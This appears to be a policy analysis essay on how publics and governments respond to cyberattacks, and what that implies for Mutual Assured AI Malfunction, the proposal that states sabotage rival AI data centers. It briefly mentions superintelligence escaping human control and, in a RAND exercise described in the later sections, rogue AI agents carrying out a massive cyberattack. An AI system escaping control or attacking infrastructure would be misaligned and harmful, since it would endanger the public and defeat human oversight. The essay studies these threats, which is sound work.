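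In *Video Message of Prime Minister Edi Rama* (2022), Rama called the damage "minimal" compared with the attackers' goals and said that all systems were working again. Yet he described his "extreme" response as "fully proportionate to the gravity and risk of the cyberattack", according to DW's *Albania cuts ties with Iran amid cyberattack allegations* (2022). He was judging the attack by what the hackers had tried to do. Lin-Greenberg's officers may have reasoned similarly about the crewed plane whose pilot survived.

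The investigation lasted almost eight weeks, the kind of delay that Kreps and Das think lets public opinion form. But Rama justified the decision by citing the danger of the attack, not public anger. Showing that voters pushed him would require polls or protests from those weeks, or ministers' accounts of their deliberations. He may also have expected voters to welcome a firm response even if they hadn't asked for one.

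The attacks on Israel and Albania both largely failed, so the harm they did cannot explain the strong responses. The war in Gaza made bombing an easy choice for Israel. Albania could express its outrage by closing an embassy, which was far less risky than using force.

### A record without mass deaths

No known cyberattack has killed large numbers of people. None of the 433 incidents in the newer dataset scores above 6 for severity, on a scale where 10 means massive death. Governments might have held back because they tolerate hacking or because the harm was small, and the record fits both explanations equally well.

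The American response to the 2019 drone shootdown suggests that governments can also hold back after physical attacks that do little harm. A dataset that scored physical sabotage between rivals on the same severity scale as cyberattacks would show whether such restraint is typical. If bombs and malware that did equal damage drew equally mild responses, the type of weapon would not explain why governments hold back after cyberattacks.

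Even the more serious cyberattacks are too few to support a firm conclusion. Only three operations from 2000 to 2016 scored 6, and none drew a known military response. If governments answered such attacks with force 60 percent of the time, the chance of no military response in three cases would still be about 6 percent.

Attackers also choose how much damage to do. States have generally stayed well below full-scale cyberwar, as Healey noted in 2013. They may do so because they expect a cyberattack that kills many people to be answered with missiles. If so, governments have rarely faced the kind of attack that would make them retaliate, and their past restraint is a poor guide to how they would respond to one. The Naval War College teams held back even after very destructive cyberattacks, but those attacks took place in a game.

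### Images, names and partisan argument

Survey respondents may read that thousands of people died, but after a real attack they would also see the victims' faces and hear from their families in the news. If anger raises demand for retaliation, as Shandler and colleagues found, this coverage should raise demand further. SolarWinds is not a test of this idea because it killed or injured no one.

After a real attack, opposing parties may also dispute who was responsible, how much harm was done and whether the president is using the crisis for political gain. Most experiments leave out such disputes and simply name the attacker. Kreps and Das's experiment suggests that disputes about the attacker's identity reduce support for retaliation.

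But the parties' supporters do not always divide when politicians do. Trump dismissed the SolarWinds hack, while Biden promised to punish those responsible. A few weeks later, Democrats and Republicans were almost equally supportive of hacking the Russian government. Trump had left office by then, which may have weakened his influence, and fewer than one in five Americans had heard a great deal about the hack. A sitting president who cast doubt on a widely reported attack could have a larger effect.

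Baram points out that whether people know about a cyberattack may affect the decision to retaliate. Officials can often keep a hack secret while they choose a response, as Israel's military apparently did in 2019, and this sometimes prevents public debate. They would have much more trouble concealing a cyberattack that killed thousands of people, so public demand could influence the response to such an attack more than it has influenced responses so far.

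## What follows for sabotage that wrecks a data center and kills no one

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which states would threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects. A state could carry out such a threat at bearable risk if the public in the sabotaged country would settle for sanctions or a hack in return, but doing so could start a war between nuclear powers if that public would demand missile strikes.

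### How MAIM would work

The proposal concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a state with sole control of it could overpower its rivals, and that a state that lost control of it would endanger everyone. Rivals would be in danger either way, so they would disable the project before it produced superintelligence. A government that expects this has less reason to race to build it.

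The threatened sabotage escalates in steps. It begins with espionage and covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run, the long computation that produces an AI model. Overt cyberattacks come next, then physical strikes on data centers, and finally threats against assets unrelated to AI. In *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis explains that escalating gradually lets a rival back down before the damage becomes severe and lets the attacker find out whether mild measures are enough.

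*Superintelligence Strategy* also advises states to build AI data centers in remote places, so that a strike on one would not endanger a city. This advice draws on the idea of "city avoidance" in nuclear planning. The paper predicts that some cyberattacks on the lower steps of the ladder would bring "minimal diplomatic fallout". The advice on siting makes most sense if deaths drive escalation, as the effects-based view holds. The prediction about cyberattacks would also fit the means-based and covertness views.

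### Why the victim's response has to stay limited

Suppose that a state gains B by delaying a rival's AI project and that sabotage succeeds with probability s. Suppose also that sabotage leads to a major war with probability r, and that the war would cost the state L. Sabotage is worthwhile when:

s × B > r × L

If a war would be ten times as bad as the delay is good, and sabotage works 80 percent of the time, the state should hold back whenever it puts the chance of war above 8 percent. A rival that understands this can keep racing as long as it makes retaliation look likely enough. A state that underestimates the chance of war may start one by going ahead with the sabotage.

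Public restraint in the victim's country would lower r, which would make threats of sabotage more believable. It would also make sabotage less risky for the attacker, so there might be more of it.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that the biggest weakness in MAIM's threats is the risk that a victim could deter the sabotage itself. They also doubt that a victim could always tell who had attacked it. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say that MAIM depends on neither retaliation nor attribution. A state sabotages a project because it fears the project, not to retaliate for an attack, and the risk of sabotage can deter a rival even if nobody can prove who would be behind it.

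That fairly answers the complaint that MAIM lacks the guaranteed retaliation of nuclear deterrence, but it does not settle whether fear of the victim's response would deter a state from sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as officials grasp the dangers of superintelligence, after which states could justify sabotage "diplomatically and domestically". "Domestically" here refers to the attacker's public, but the victim's public would also have to accept the justification, or at least not demand much retaliation.

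*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that MAIM can slow AI development without escalation only if the main parties already share its premises, and that there may always be someone who "doesn't get the word". Voters are especially likely not to have heard of MAIM. Officials in Beijing might see a wrecked data center in Nevada as a limited measure against a dangerous project while most Americans see it as an unprovoked attack.

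### The critique from RAND

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, a research organization that advises the US government, published an early critique of MAIM. Mazarr restates its main objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argue that the threat is not credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. Each side would watch the other with growing suspicion, which could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

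According to the critique, the threat of sabotage also may not deter anyone, because a government that halts its AI program to avoid sabotage loses roughly what it would have lost to the sabotage.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that many of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. Poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs, for example, could still push states into early attacks. They argue that a known escalation ladder, inspections of data centers and talks about red lines would make such attacks less likely. Even a rival determined to race would have to spend money protecting its program, and might avoid the riskiest methods.

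The reply is persuasive about where the tension comes from but less so about the victim's response, because a government can agree on an escalation ladder with its rival and still face voters who never agreed to it. One of Hendrycks and Khoja's own examples also points toward fierce retaliation. They note that US generals have indicated they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force, and that no rival seems keen to test how destructive an attack would have to be. If that vague threshold deters attacks on the power grid, it could also deter sabotage of data centers.

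Under Mazarr's alternative, the United States and China would pledge not to attack each other's AI programs. They would also disperse and protect their data centers and preserve their ability to retaliate, so that no attacker could expect to get away with a strike. His plan therefore works better if people expect the victim to hit back hard, whereas MAIM works better if they expect restraint.

### The case for expecting restraint

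Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* lists policies that would suit someone who prefers MAIM to an American race for superintelligence. One is to build data centers far from people and keep them separate from critical military and civilian infrastructure, so that sabotage would kill fewer people and carry less risk of escalation.

Lin-Greenberg's wargame supports him, since only the teams that lost an aircrew recommended strikes. Developers are already moving to rural areas for other reasons. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* cites a Pew Research Center finding that 87 percent of existing US data centers are in urban areas, but two thirds of planned ones are in rural areas.

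However, putting a data center in a rural area achieves only part of what Delaney recommends. A remote data center still has staff, and if it runs software for hospitals and banks, losing it will affect people in cities. Remote siting could also make an attack more tempting, because the attacker would expect to kill fewer people.

Delaney notes that cyberattacks are already a normal part of international rivalry, and as of 2020 no state was known to have answered another's cyberattack with physical force. He also argues that Americans care little about gaining a decisive military advantage through AI but would care a great deal about avoiding nuclear war if it seemed likely. An elected government might therefore prefer to negotiate.

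Abecassis describes tabletop exercises in which the United States and China often covertly sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both sides kept developing AI, but more slowly, in what he calls a stable dynamic. The exercises are some evidence that officials would tolerate sabotage, though he calls the sample limited. They provide little evidence about public demand for retaliation, since voters cannot get angry about sabotage that their government keeps secret.

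Delaney thinks there is about a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. He gives a 60 percent chance that China, if it expects this, will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60 percent chance that the United States will then back down. Multiplying the three gives about a 25 percent chance that all of this happens. If the chance of backing down were 30 percent, the result would be about 13 percent. The actual drop would probably be larger, because China would be less willing to attack if it expected a fierce response.

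### The case for expecting fierce retaliation

Delaney warns that a victim may see an attack on AI infrastructure as more escalatory than the attacker intended, because that infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military power. A data center that trains commercial models could also do work for the armed forces. Officials who did not know what else the attacker planned might treat its loss as the start of a war.

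He also expects that physical strikes on American soil could bring fierce retaliation. There is little history to check this against, since nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct conflict. The experiments on lost aircraft don't test it directly either, because they were set abroad.

Governments can also commit in advance to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States promises massive retaliation for sabotage, protects its AI projects and hides their progress. They call it risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines. As a precedent, they cite the 2018 US nuclear posture review, under which the government might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike.

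A promise like this could lead to a harsh response even if few voters initially wanted one, because a president who had made it would look weak if he did nothing. But rivals might not believe a promise that most Americans thought excessive, as Kreps and Schneider said of nuclear threats against hackers. A promise to destroy one of the attacker's data centers in return would be easier to believe and could still start a cycle of strikes.

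Politics could also make retaliation more likely. Delaney notes that giving in to sabotage may look like weakness, which would help politicians who favor confrontation. He thinks American escalation is likely if China sabotages US projects while racing ahead with its own, because the sabotage would then look like an attempt to win the race rather than to make everyone safer.

These arguments are plausible, but nobody has measured how much any of these factors would add to public demand for retaliation.

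### One data center, four kinds of sabotage

In four hypothetical cases, a rival state sabotages an American company's AI data center in peacetime. In the first, malware corrupts a training run but leaves the machines intact. In the second, malware ruins several billion dollars' worth of hardware. In the third, a drone strike does the same damage to an empty hall. In the fourth, the same strike kills seven staff.

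The three views, in their strict forms, predict different levels of demand for retaliation:

| Version | Means-based | Effects-based | Covertness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Corrupted training run** | Low | Low | Low if the culprit is in doubt, high if officials name it quickly and confidently |
| **Hardware ruined by malware** | Low | Low if only deaths count, higher if money does too | Same as for the corrupted run, given equal certainty |
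| **Drone strike on an empty hall** | High | Same as for the malware that ruins hardware | Same again, though people may learn the culprit sooner |
| **Drone strike that kills seven staff** | High | Highest | Same as for the empty hall, given equal certainty |

No survey appears to have tested any of these versions, or any other sabotage of a data center, so predictions about them have to be based on studies of other attacks.

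The closest results for **the corrupted training run** come from polls after the SolarWinds hack, in which far more Americans supported hacking Russia in return than supported airstrikes. The match is fairly good because in both cases a rival state breaks into American computers and nobody is hurt. But SolarWinds was espionage, whereas corrupting a training run destroys work.

The damage may also be small. Abecassis points out that developers track a model's performance closely during training and can go back to an earlier saved version. If engineers blamed the failure on an ordinary fault, the public would not demand retaliation. Demand could arise later if the company had already released the corrupted model and it had caused harm.

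The evidence is less helpful for **hardware ruined by malware**. Leal and Musgrave's respondents ranked billions of dollars in damage alongside several deaths, but thefts on that scale drew little support for airstrikes in Kreps and Das's experiment. Neither study described ruined machines, and respondents may care more about stolen savings than about a technology company's equipment.

Stuxnet, the malware that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, is the best-known real case, but it provides no measure of what the Iranian public wanted. Abecassis expects malware to slow an AI project rather than stop it, because Stuxnet probably damaged only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. A victim that has lost a tenth of its machines may feel less pressure to retaliate than one that has lost a whole building.

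**A drone strike on an empty hall** is even further from anything researchers have measured. Lin-Greenberg's planners recommended no strikes after losing a drone, and President Trump called off airstrikes after Iran shot one down in 2019. Both cases involved a drone and no deaths, but the target was a military aircraft abroad that officers regarded as replaceable. Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centers in March 2026 hit the same kind of target, but they took place during a war, and no poll isolated their effect.

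The evidence is better for **the strike that kills seven staff**. The closest match is Shandler and colleagues' train derailment, which also killed seven people and drew lukewarm support for retaliatory strikes. Lin-Greenberg's planners reacted much more strongly to losing an aircrew, and a deadly attack on an American plane clearly raised support for force in Dafoe and colleagues' survey. The main differences from this case are that Shandler and colleagues described terrorism rather than an attack by a state, and that the aircraft were abroad.

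If Shandler and colleagues' results carried over directly, moving from malware to a physical attack would raise support by about 0.2 points on their six-point scale, and seven deaths would add about another 0.2. Lin-Greenberg's wargame suggests that deaths would matter far more than that, at least to officers. The order in the table, from the corrupted run up to the deadly strike, is therefore the most likely one, but the size of each step is a guess. The evidence is weakest for the two versions in which expensive machines are wrecked and nobody dies, and the hope that escalation under MAIM would stay limited depends heavily on those two.

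### What could end the restraint

Sabotaging a data center could kill people indirectly by taking down a hospital's systems or an emergency call center. Such deaths are harder to count than deaths in an explosion, and they may come days later. Kreps and Schneider suggested that this kind of delay might soften the public's reaction, but nobody has tested whether people give indirect deaths the same weight as direct ones.

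The risk depends on what the data center does. Losing a facility that only trains new models would mostly delay its owner's research, while losing one that runs software for other organizations could endanger people hundreds of miles away. Separating the two kinds of work, as Delaney's advice about civilian infrastructure implies, might limit deaths more than moving the building would.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that frontier AI development requires billions of dollars' worth of hardware. Leal and Musgrave's results suggest that a loss that large could anger the public even if nobody died. But the reaction may depend on who bears the loss. A company and its insurers would pay for most of the equipment, while ordinary people might notice only if services failed or their retirement savings fell.

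Doubt about the culprit helps limit the response, but it interferes with another part of MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja want early sabotage to serve as a message to a rival that it has crossed a line. The rival cannot understand the message unless it knows, or can guess, who sent it. A clearer message also makes it easier for the rival's public to decide whom to punish.

A state that has threatened sabotage will also be the obvious suspect. Jardine, Porter and Shandler found that Americans wanted about 60 percent certainty before retaliating, and were quicker to blame a rival such as China than an ally. If few countries had both the motive and the means to attack an AI project, many people might reach that level of certainty before investigators did.

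Officials would still want evidence of who was responsible. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played the president's senior national security advisers after a massive cyberattack that the government was struggling to attribute. Across the four runs of the scenario, identifying the attacker emerged as a key need in shaping the response. The attackers were rogue AI agents, a possibility that could also make real sabotage harder to attribute.

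Nearly all the surveys describe a single attack, but wrecking one data center would do little to stop a determined state. A published model of physical strikes on AI hardware implies that an attacker would have to hit dozens of sites to delay a rival's progress by a few years. The rival could rebuild and concentrate its surviving computers on its leading project. A strike on one empty data center might serve as a warning, but a serious attempt to hold back a rival would look more like an air campaign.

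A long campaign would probably cause casualties. Suppose an attacker hits 40 sites and has a 95 percent chance of killing no one at each. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that nobody dies in the campaign is 0.95 to the 40th power, or about 13 percent. Even with a 99 percent chance at each site, it is only about 67 percent. Once someone died, the evidence on lethal physical attacks would be a better guide to the public's response than the evidence on attacks on empty buildings.

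Theory gives reason to expect sabotage to recur. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the race between the United States and China as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. In the model, cooperation produces the most economic growth, but both sides choose sabotage. Adding repeated rounds or the possibility of preemptive strikes makes the rivalry less stable.

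Repeated sabotage could provoke stronger responses, as Lin-Greenberg expects for drones, or people could get used to it, as the players in Abecassis's exercises seem to have done. No experiment has followed the same respondents through a series of attacks, so the effect of repetition on public demand is unknown.

### Whether dislike of data centers would dampen anger

Americans might be less angry about the loss of a data center because many of them dislike data centers. This is conjecture, because the 2026 polls measured opposition to building data centers and none of the results discussed here concern attacks on them.

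Opposition to data centers is widespread, but its measured size varies by poll. In a Gallup poll, seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center in their area, and 48 percent were strongly opposed (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). Axios reported a survey the same month by the consulting firm Milltown Partners, in which only 34 percent of registered voters opposed a data center near their home and 38 percent were in favor. Different wording and samples could explain much of the gap, so neither figure is a precise measure of hostility.

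Hostility to data centers has grown, however. POLITICO's *Poll* (2026) found in October that half of Americans opposed a data center within three miles of their home, up from 28 percent in January. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* reported that opposition had risen 12 percentage points in four months, to 61 percent in early summer. In late November, Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* showed that opposition continued after the midterm elections.

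People can object to a data center near their homes without thinking it is bad for the country, so polls about the country as a whole are more relevant to how Americans might react to an attack. In August, 51 percent of Americans called new data centers bad for the country and 20 percent called them good, according to YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026). The Center Square's *Poll* found in June that 54 percent of voters thought data centers were not worth the strain on local resources, while 29 percent chose the alternative, that building more was important for national security and competition with China.

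The dislike also seems to extend to the companies. In an experiment described in the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), from the University of Virginia, people judged landfills, warehouses and nuclear plants on their own merits, but their opinions of data centers reflected their opinions of the AI industry. Axios reports that only 8 percent of opponents knew of a data center near their home. Some Americans might therefore see a wrecked data center as a misfortune for an industry they resent, and feel little need for retaliation.

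There are also good reasons to doubt that opposition to data centers would do much to reduce demand for retaliation. Many objections are practical. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026) cites Pew figures in which 39 percent of Americans said data centers harm the environment and 38 percent said they raise home energy costs. Someone who wants a moratorium because of electricity bills does not necessarily support a foreign government's drone attack on a data center. Leal and Musgrave also found that the type of target mattered less to respondents than the harm.

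Dislike of the company might dampen public anger after the corrupted training run, when the company seems to be the only victim. It would probably matter less after a drone strike on American soil, which many people would see as an attack on the country, and least if the strike killed seven workers.

Researchers could test this by adapting the National Security Institute's comparison. Respondents would answer questions about the AI industry and, a week later, read about the same casualty-free drone strike on a data center, a warehouse or a nuclear plant's office building. If disliking the industry reduces anger over an attack on it, the industry's opponents, but not its supporters, should want less retaliation for the data center than for the warehouse.
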